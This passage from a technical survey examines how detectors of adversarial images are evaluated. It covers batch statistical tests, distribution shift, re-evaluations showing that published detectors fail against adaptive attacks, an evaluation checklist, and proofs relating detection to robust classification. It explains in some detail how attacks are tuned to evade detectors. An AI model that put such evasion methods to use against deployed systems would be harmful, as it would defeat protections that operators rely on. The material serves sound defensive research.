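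Smaller perturbations again reduce the tests' power. With 50 inputs and a PGD budget of 2/255, USAD detected 76% of batches and SAMMD 28%. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack that moved images by only 0.072 in $L_2$ on average. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images, all of them adversarial. That rate is well above the 5% expected by chance and improves on the result of Carlini and Wagner, who detected nothing with 10,000 images, but USAD still missed more than half the batches.

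### Batches that are mostly natural

An attacker can mix adversarial images with natural ones. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is adversarial, the MMD between the batch and the natural distribution is $\pi$ times what it would be for a fully adversarial batch, and MMD² is $\pi^2$ times its value for such a batch. With 10% adversarial inputs, MMD² is 1% of its full size, so the test needs very roughly a hundred times as many inputs. Grosse and colleagues observed the same tendency in their experiments, and found that mixing in a second, hard-to-detect attack also weakened the test.

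Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, using 100 natural reference images. The table shows the share of batches in which USAD raised an alarm.

| Adversarial share | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs | 500 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
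| 1% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

SAMMD's detection rate stayed near its 5% false alarm rate even when 10% of the inputs were adversarial. USAD did much better at that share, but at 1% it was also close to chance. Larger batches helped little at the lower shares, probably in part because the reference set stayed at 100 images. Random variation in that set limits the comparison no matter how many new inputs arrive.

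When 20% of the inputs were adversarial and the perturbation budget was 4/255, the variance statistic alone detected 77.8% of batches of 50, while USAD detected only 35.0%. Protecting a test against adaptive attackers can therefore make it less likely to detect an attacker who only mixes adversarial inputs with clean ones.

False alarms also accumulate. An operator who tests a million natural inputs in separate batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests, and a significance level of 0.05 produces about 1,000 false alarms. After each alarm, someone has to find out which of the 50 inputs, if any, are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs by how much each contributes to the statistic, or passing the batch to a detector for single inputs. Their guarantee on false alarms does not cover either step.

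### Harmless changes that raise the same alarm

Operators of deployed models also use two-sample tests to notice when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared methods for detecting such shifts on image classifiers. The methods first reduce each image to fewer numbers, for example by principal component analysis or by taking the classifier's class scores. They then apply a two-sample test, either the MMD on all the numbers together or a separate test on each. The simulated shifts included noise, rotated images, changed class proportions and adversarial examples. Testing each class score separately worked best overall.

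Those separate tests were Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which use the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of reference images but only 40% of new images have a "cat" score below 0.5, the gap at that point is 30 percentage points. With ten classes, each of the ten tests must use a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. For two sets of 100 images, a gap of about 24 points in any class then triggers an alarm.

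A harmless change can produce such a gap. If cats make up 10% of the reference images but 40% of the images from a new group of users, and the classifier recognises them reliably, the distribution of cat scores alone can differ by about 30 percentage points. An attack that alters 5% of a batch can shift any of these distributions by at most 5 percentage points, so the test would flag the new users' images and miss the attack.

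A new camera can have a similar effect by changing the sharpness, noise or colour of every image. In measurements by Grosse and colleagues, blurring the digits raised the MMD to 1.021, more than the fast gradient sign method did at a budget of 0.275. Mirroring the digits had a slightly larger effect than the same attack at a budget of 0.07. The test is working correctly in all these cases, because its null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, not that there is no attacker.

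Zhou and colleagues tested their statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a set of natural images that other researchers later collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the covariance statistic flagged 7.77% of these batches and the variance statistic flagged 9.75%. Both still detected all batches of PGD images with a budget of 4/255. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, the statistics still detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the PGD batches, respectively.

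That is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift by design, and the adversarial batches contained no natural images. Images from a new camera may change the activations far more than CIFAR-10.1 did, and a batch that mixes adversarial images with natural ones may change them far less than the fully adversarial batches did.

Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the null hypothesis of equal distributions with one that allows a tolerable difference. The operator would then have to collect examples of acceptable changes in advance and use them to set the tolerance. An attacker could exploit this tolerance by keeping an attack's effect smaller than that of an ordinary change of camera.

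Rabanser and colleagues examined whether a shift is harmful once it has been detected. They trained a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, selected the inputs it most confidently classified as new, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. A sharp drop in accuracy indicates that the shift is harmful, whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. The check requires correct labels for the selected inputs, so a person usually has to label them.

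## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the detection rates so far come from zero-knowledge attacks, the easiest case for the defender.

### The classifier and the detector as one system

Adding a detector to a ten-class classifier gives the system an eleventh possible output, "rejected". The attacker needs an input that the whole system assigns to one of the nine wrong classes. This is the same search as before, on a larger system with one more output to avoid, whether the rejection comes from a second network, a density score or an extra class. Carlini and Wagner therefore find it unsurprising that adversarial examples, which can fool one network, can also fool a network and its detector together.

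For a natural image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker is looking for a member of the set

$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon,\; C(x') \neq C(x),\; s(x') \le \tau\},$$

where $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold. Suppose that a detector flags 99% of the images that a particular attack produces. The attack took no account of $s$, and each of its images is only one of many misclassified images within the budget. One unflagged image among them is enough for the attacker. An adaptive evaluation searches for that image directly. If the search succeeds, the system has failed on $x$. If it fails, either $S(x)$ is empty or the search was poor, and it is often hard to tell which.

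The same image also has to meet both conditions. Suppose 80% of an attack's images pass the detector and 30% fool the classifier. The share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so an evaluator has to count it directly.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods from seven papers in this way. Seven of the methods had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They used their own attack, always with a target class, and measured how far it had to move an image in $L_2$ distance.

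The table gives the results for each level of attacker knowledge. Some of the gaps are there because a limited-knowledge test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

| Method | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker | Limited-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST; 70% on CIFAR-10 at 40% false positives | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | Attack succeeds 98% of the time |
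| Separate network on the image | Detects 98% on MNIST; CIFAR-10 as above | Attack succeeds 100% of the time | As above |
| Network on the activations | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10 at 28% false positives | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds 84% of the time, or 98% with larger changes |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST; no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds | Not reported |
| Classifier restricted to the leading components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network | Not reported |
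| PCA of the activations | First stage detects 62% on MNIST at 37% false positives; 56% on CIFAR-10 at 40% | Not needed | Not needed |
| Batch test (MMD) | Misses the attack | Not needed | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds on MNIST | Attack succeeds equally well |
| Dropout disagreement | Detects 75% on MNIST; 95% on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds 98% of the time | Attack succeeds 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% with larger changes |
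| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of weakly misclassified images | Attack succeeds with no larger changes | Not reported |

Several methods failed even against attackers who did not know about them. In the same reimplementation, Metzen and colleagues' activation-based network detected 99% of fast-gradient and JSMA images, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, and with too many false positives for practical use. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very sensitive to its training settings, so a better-trained copy might have done somewhat better. The extra-class method appeared to work very well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged 40% of natural inputs.

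The PCA detector for activations has several stages and accepts an image only if every stage does, so its false positives accumulate. Five independent stages, each with a 37% false positive rate, would reject 90% of natural images. The complete detector rejected 92% of them on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

No change of threshold can repair kernel density on CIFAR-10, because it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more natural than their originals.

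### Blank borders and weak baselines

The image PCA detector worked on MNIST only because standard attacks disturb the black borders that the data set's makers left around each digit. A one-line check that the border is black would probably have detected the attacks about as well.

An adversarial example does not need to change an image's border. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector with images that differed from the originals only in the leading components, which the detector ignores.

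The method that restricts the classifier to the leading components is also based on the assumption that attacks depend on the late ones. Fooling a small fully connected network took a perturbation nearly three times as large when the network used only 25 components as when it used all 784. However, an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack. When Carlini and Wagner applied the restriction to a convolutional network, it added no robustness, so the apparent gain came from comparing the method with a weak classifier.

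### Evaded detectors can still have some value

An attack that always succeeds may still have to change the image more than it would without the detector. The next table shows the average $L_2$ distance that the perfect-knowledge attacker needed.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network on the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
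| Dropout disagreement | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Network on the activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout disagreement | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 | About fivefold |

Carlini and Wagner say the dropout detector forced them to alter images more than any other detector did, by a distance of 3.68, although their figure for kernel density on MNIST is slightly higher. Dropout is still the most resistant of the ten, because it also worked on CIFAR-10. It detected 60% of the images from their first attack, which they had modelled on the attacks that defeated other detectors. They traced this to the numerical behaviour of their objective, replaced the objective and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

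Dropout resists attack because it turns off nodes at random. An attacker cannot know which nodes will be off and has to find an image that fools nearly all versions of the network, which is about as hard as fooling a network they have never seen. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

Whether a larger perturbation matters depends on who or what else checks the image. Spread evenly, the CIFAR-10 distances of 0.169 and 1.1 correspond to changes of about 0.8 and 5 levels out of 255 per colour value, and people notice neither. On MNIST, the distances needed to evade kernel density and dropout approach the point where people begin to see that something is wrong, so the detector helps if a person also looks at the image. It can also help if a second check reacts to large perturbations or if the attacker faces a firm limit. A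 limit of 3.0, for example, would allow the average attack on an undefended MNIST network but not the average attack on one protected by kernel density. An attacker who uploads images to a fully automatic system may not care about the extra distance.

The distances support only a rough ranking, because the detectors ran on different networks. Aldahdooh and colleagues criticise the study for not comparing the detectors' performance. All the attacks had a target class, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer would need smaller changes.

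### Re-evaluations from 2018 to 2024

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attack is limited only by the stated threat model, and it no longer counts as adaptive if the defender then changes the defence. The paper compares the final attack to test data, which are no longer useful for evaluating a model once a designer has tuned the model on them.

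*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, and found every one substantially weaker than claimed. They reported on every defence they had originally selected, rather than only the failures. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

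One of the detectors, the noise-based score of Roth and colleagues, reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The score adds two quantities: how far noise shifts the image towards another class, and how confident the classifier was before the noise. PGD images score high because the classifier is unusually confident about them, and Carlini-Wagner images do because they lie close to a class boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. The detector relied on traits of these two attacks, so when Tramèr and colleagues produced images whose class scores resembled those of an ordinary natural image, it flagged only 17% of them. A version with ten kinds of noise flagged 10%, since more checks require looser thresholds to keep the same false positive rate. After a further adjustment to the attack, the detection rate was zero.

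A second detector combined a noise check with a count of the steps an attack would need to change the predicted class. Its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack that optimized four objectives at once. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it completely on CIFAR-10 with a simpler search. They also found that the designers' implementation of PGD omitted a standard step, which made the designers' attack much weaker.

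The per-class detectors of GAT held up best. Each had been trained on attacks against itself, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the method to withstand such attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still handles correctly, at 5% false positives and a budget of 8/255. It fell from a claimed 30% to 11% for the version that adds the detectors to an ordinary classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version that classifies with the detectors alone. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered the figures by only about one more percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. But 37% is still less than a single classifier achieves with the older method of training on correctly labelled PGD images.

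Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why many adaptive tests had been too weak. An attack that adds together the two aims of fooling the classifier and evading the detector may keep lowering a detector score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the right answer. It then uses up its perturbation budget without coming closer to success. Their attack instead optimizes only for the condition that the image does not yet meet.

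They tested the attack on four recent detectors, with full knowledge of each. The honeypot detector adds deliberate weaknesses to the classifier and flags attacks that exploit them. Dense-layer analysis trains a network on activations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector checks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. The table shows the share of attacks that both reached their target class and evaded the detector, using the better of two versions of the attack.

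| Detector | Original test, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity | At most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255, most attacks succeeded even when the detector rejected half of all natural images. Dense-layer analysis kept some resistance at the smaller limit. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took only minutes on one graphics processor. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's original group of classifiers with a small neural network. The result shows that the pixel features are easy to imitate, but it is probably weaker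 evidence about the published system.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three re-evaluations, so the evidence depends heavily on a few researchers. This is less worrying because the detectors' designers confirmed the results.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a dispute over what such a test should include. The designers of Sabre, a published defence, considered a test adaptive if it ran a fixed set of attacks and reported the worst result. They also argued that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. The paper replies that hundreds of papers already offer robustness to a fixed list of attacks, and that any attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. Both replies seem right. It makes no sense for a threat model to give the attacker the classifier's weights but forbid adding random noise.

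*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) responds to these failures by training the detector against attacks on itself, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. The strength of the attack used in training limits how robust the detector can become. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

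### How detection papers of 2025 and 2026 test themselves

Papers differ in whether they test against attackers who know about the detector. Yang and colleagues tested their 51 image measurements only against zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know a detector is in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, detect attacks by measuring how strongly an image matches a fixed list of general text descriptions. In their main threat model, the attacker has full access to the vision-language model and targets only its scores, so the "white-box" label on the main experiments refers to the classifier. They study detector-aware attacks separately.

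*GeoDetect* (2026), another detector for vision-language models, measures how an image's features lie relative to those of a batch of natural images. One test uses the step-by-step attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. In another, the attacker knows the type of detector, its score and how its designers set the threshold, but has a different batch of natural images. This attacker has limited knowledge in this report's terms, although the paper describes both tests as white-box.

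Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the classifier and the batch test. The attack subtracts the test statistic from the classifier's error without a weight to balance the two. If one quantity is much larger than the other, the attack will mostly ignore the smaller one, a problem Bryniarski and colleagues had described. USAD's high detection rates under adaptive attack may therefore be partly due to an unbalanced objective.

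*Learning to Verify* follows the 2017 advice more closely than most. Its detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first and trains on images made to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the first classifier's answer. The tests attack this score directly and include attack methods not used in training. The last column gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector.

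| Images | Attack | True positives at 1% false positives | True positives at 5% false positives | Bypassed the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner style | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| House numbers | PGD | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| House numbers | Carlini-Wagner style | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner style | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

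These figures are low, but the verifier did better than four older kinds of score under the same $L_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it flagged Carlini-Wagner images less often than natural ones at the 5% setting. This pattern may depend more on the attack's budget than on its type. PGD had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in $L_2$, while the Carlini-Wagner attack could move it by 3.0. On STL-10, the verifier detected the Carlini-Wagner attack more easily. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels square, and if the experiment kept that size, 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance of about 5.2, so the Carlini-Wagner attack had the smaller budget there.

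The detector caught two other attacks missing from its training data at almost the same rate as PGD, 38.6% and 39.0% on CIFAR-10 at 5% false positives. Both attacks used gradients and the same $L_\infty$ budget, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform against attacks of a different kind.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders reply that few real attackers have the detector's parameters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and usually cannot query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to avoid detection and consider simple blind changes more practical. The phishing attackers who cropped and blurred their images made changes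 of this kind. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret added very little protection in Carlini and Wagner's transfer experiments. They gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other. The attacker built a substitute for the extra-class detector and attacked that. The resulting images fooled the defender's system 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, against 5.1 when neither side used a detector. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data needed no larger changes than one with full knowledge. Against the dropout detector, a 98% success rate took 15% more distance than the full-knowledge attack.

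Keeping the classifier secret helps more. Without a detector, the transferred attack needed a distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time and depend on a very similar substitute. The 98% figure comes from an attack that made large changes and used a substitute the attacker had trained in the same way on similar data. For the separate detectors, Carlini and Wagner also assumed that the attacker knew the classifier exactly.

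In the particle-physics experiments in *Shapes are not enough*, attacks built mostly on other training runs of the same network fooled the network about 70% of the time, and a detector reduced this to 5–8%. This protection is useful, but the attacks did not take the detector into account. The result supports the reply for attackers who cannot reproduce the classifier and do not suspect a detector.

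Attackers also don't need a substitute model if they can query the system. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes how Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients from a classifier's outputs, even with a limited number of queries or with scores for only the top few classes. If attackers can see which inputs are rejected, they also learn about the detector. A system that outsiders cannot query is much less exposed to these attacks than a public one.

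A designer can therefore reasonably choose to defend only against attackers with limited knowledge, provided that the paper makes this clear and the attacker used in the test knows what kind of detector to expect. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge is still worthwhile, because it measures how much protection would remain if the parameters leaked.

### A checklist for evaluating a detector

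The steps below start with the ways to find a failure that take the least work. Most come from Carlini and Wagner, and the warning signs at the end come mainly from Tramèr and colleagues.

1. Test with strong iterative attacks. The fast gradient sign method and JSMA are useful only as a first check. For each image, count the best result over all attacks, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends. Two attacks that each succeed on half the images may together succeed on all of them.
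2. Include attacks that were absent from training. They should differ in the distance they use and in how they search, and the evaluator should report budgets in a form that allows comparison.
3. Attack the finished detector and classifier together with full knowledge of both. Design the attack for this detector, keep it simple and count only images that fool both parts. An automated set of attacks cannot replace this step, and any later change to the detector requires a new attack.
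4. Report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, preferably with the whole ROC curve. On an even mixture, 60% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 20% of attacks without a false alarm, or that it catches all of them and rejects 80% of natural images.
5. Use several data sets. MNIST alone is not enough, and Carlini and Wagner expected that CIFAR-10 would eventually become too easy as well.
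6. Release the code and the trained parameters, so that others can attack the same system. All thirteen groups in the 2020 re-evaluation had published their code or supplied it on request.
7. Look for signs that the test attack was too weak:
   - The adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the detector.
   - The attack still fails with an enormous budget. With 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should score much above chance.
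   - Random changes, or attacks without gradients, work better than gradient-based ones.
   - Two similar objectives give very different results. In the flawed PGD test, one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%.
   - More steps or restarts keep raising the success rate, so the attack had not finished.
   - The attack can improve its objective without coming closer to fooling the system.

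## Checking a detection claim against what theory allows

Adaptive attacks take time and skill to design. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a quicker check that needs only the published error rates. The paper proves that a detector that withstands every attack within a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within $\epsilon/2$. If that classifier would be far more robust than the best known ones, the detection claim is probably wrong. This result applies to single inputs and gives a number to compare with existing classifiers, unlike the argument of Grosse and colleagues that adversarial inputs must differ in distribution.

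### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Let $f$ again be the classifier and detector together, with $\bot$ for a rejection. The system is robust on a natural image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the natural image and labels it correctly, so $f(x) = y$.
- It rejects or correctly labels every input within the budget, so $f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\}$ whenever $d(x, \hat x) \le \epsilon$.

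The first condition excludes a system that rejects every input. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of natural images that meet both conditions.

Given a possibly perturbed input $\hat x$, the new classifier $g$ returns $f$'s label if $f$ accepts $\hat x$. If $f$ rejects it, $g$ searches all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns $f$'s label for that point. If there is no such point, $g$ guesses.

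To see why this works, suppose $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$.

1. The original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and $f$ accepts it. The search therefore always has at least one point to find.
2. Let $x'$ be any point in the search area. By the triangle inequality, $d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$.
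3. Since $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, it either rejects $x'$ or labels it $y$. Any accepted point therefore has the right label, and $g$ returns $y$.

The search can use any point that $f$ accepts, even if it isn't the original image. The same reasoning applies when $f$ accepts $\hat x$ itself. Therefore, $g$'s robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least as high as $f$'s at $\epsilon$, and $g$ loses no accuracy on natural images.

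Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips.

Suppose a paper claims 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An attacker changes each colour value of a test image by at most 4/255. The search then covers every image within 4/255 of the attacked one in each value. These images include the original, and all of them are within 8/255 of it. The claim therefore implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without additional data reached about 79%.

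### What the result rules out

Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search about $10^{2931}$ images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, and a change of up to 4/255 leaves nine possibilities for each value. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted points, which the proof does not allow.

The construction does preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate. It needs no further training data because it takes a trained detector and changes only how the system handles new inputs. This matters because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with Gaussian classes, greater robustness requires more examples regardless of computing power. Adversarially trained classifiers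 can already label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they still misclassify many new images under attack. Tramèr therefore considers the slow 90% classifier about as surprising as a fast one would be.

Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing time also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. If no classifier for some task can exceed 60% robust accuracy at 4/255, no detector can exceed 60% at 8/255. (One passage in the paper halves the distance instead, but the theorem supports doubling it.)

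Limits on robust classification that depend on computing time do not carry over to detection. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which a very robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A fast detector for that task would imply only a slow classifier, which is consistent with their result, so fast detection could still be easier than fast classification.

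The construction does all of its extra computation after the classifier receives an input, and it is also unclear how much a classifier gains from computation at that stage. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that such computation can strengthen defences for certain generative tasks, in which an input may have many valid answers. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and they show no such advantage for classification.

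Tramèr's definition of robust detection lets a system reject perturbed inputs without penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that such a system can reject many slightly perturbed images that it could have labelled correctly. They propose penalizing rejection most heavily for the smallest perturbations. A detector that rejects a photograph because of ordinary camera noise would do badly by their measure but could still be perfectly robust by Tramèr's.

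### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, the robust accuracy with detection is at least

$$1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} - R,$$

where FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses and $R$ is the classifier's ordinary error rate. This is a cautious estimate, since it may count the same image twice. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, at an $L_2$ budget of 4.0. That gives at least 56%, and so implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at 2.0. The best classifier available for comparison reached 10%.

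The table gives the results for some of the detectors described earlier.

| Images | Detector | Claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Extra class | $L_\infty$, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Local intrinsic dimensionality | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | NIC | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
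| CIFAR-10 | Noise-based score | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Feature squeezing | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better than the state of the art. This is fair for most of them, but the smallest gap was only two percentage points. The largest gap was on MNIST, where Raghuram and colleagues' detector implied a robust accuracy of 74% and the best classifier scored 0%. They allowed a perturbation budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often turn one digit into another.

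Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and the check treats those results as if they held against every attack. A designer could reply that the paper never claimed they did. That reply would avoid the contradiction, but it would concede that the detection rate does not apply to attackers who adapt.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise-based score passed easily, with 66% against 79%, yet an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

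Robust classifiers have improved since 2022. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with the same set of attacks. The best CIFAR-10 classifier there has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between that figure and its 93.6% accuracy on natural images, so a claim of 90% detection at 8/255 is less implausible than it was in 2022.

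Several of the older claims are still implausible. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and the claim for a 2019 detector by Li and colleagues implies 80% at 13/255. Robust accuracy can only fall as the allowed perturbation grows, so no CIFAR-10 classifier in the survey's 8/255 category can exceed 75.28% at either size. The claim for NIC implies 96% at 2/255, but none of these classifiers gets more than about 95.2% right even on natural images.

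Some detection claims on ImageNet may no longer be remarkable. NIC's claim implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, when the best classifier in the comparison reached 55%. Bunzel reports classifiers with up to about 64% at 4/255, and these could well reach 68% at 1/255. The CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 date from 2018 to 2024, so unlisted classifiers from 2025 and 2026 may be more robust than those listed.

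### Turning a robust classifier into a detector

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that rejects an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it receives a different label. If an attacker moves an image by $\epsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the attacked image is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the robust classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels the attacked image, that label differs from the midpoint's, and the detector rejects the image. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any natural image that has a differently labeled point within $\epsilon/2$.

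Checking every point within the perturbation budget of an input is impossible, but a certified classifier can sometimes prove that none of them has a different label. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) encloses all the outputs the network could produce within the budget in a larger, simpler region. If the predicted class is the same throughout that region, the input cannot be the result of a successful attack, because the original image would also be within the budget and would have the same label. A detector that flags every input without such a proof misses no successful attack within the budget, but it also flags some natural images.

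Certified results fit the factor of two closely. The certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reaches 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. The agreement is suggestive, but the reduction is less informative for certified results, because with unlimited computation it would be easy to certify a classifier by checking every nearby point.

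### Certified detection from a Lipschitz bound

In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published a simpler test based on two quantities. The margin $q(x)$ is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the scores can change:

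$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|,$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the list of class scores.

Suppose an attack within an $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$ changes the predicted class from "cat" to "dog". Before the attack, "cat" led "dog" by at least $q(x)$. Afterwards, "dog" leads "cat" by at least $q(\hat x)$, so the difference between the two scores has changed by at least $q(x) + q(\hat x)$. The list of scores can move by at most $L\epsilon$. The difference between two scores changes most when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, $L\epsilon/\sqrt2$ each, which adds up to $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$. Therefore

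$$q(\hat x) \le \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon - q(x) \le \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon.$$

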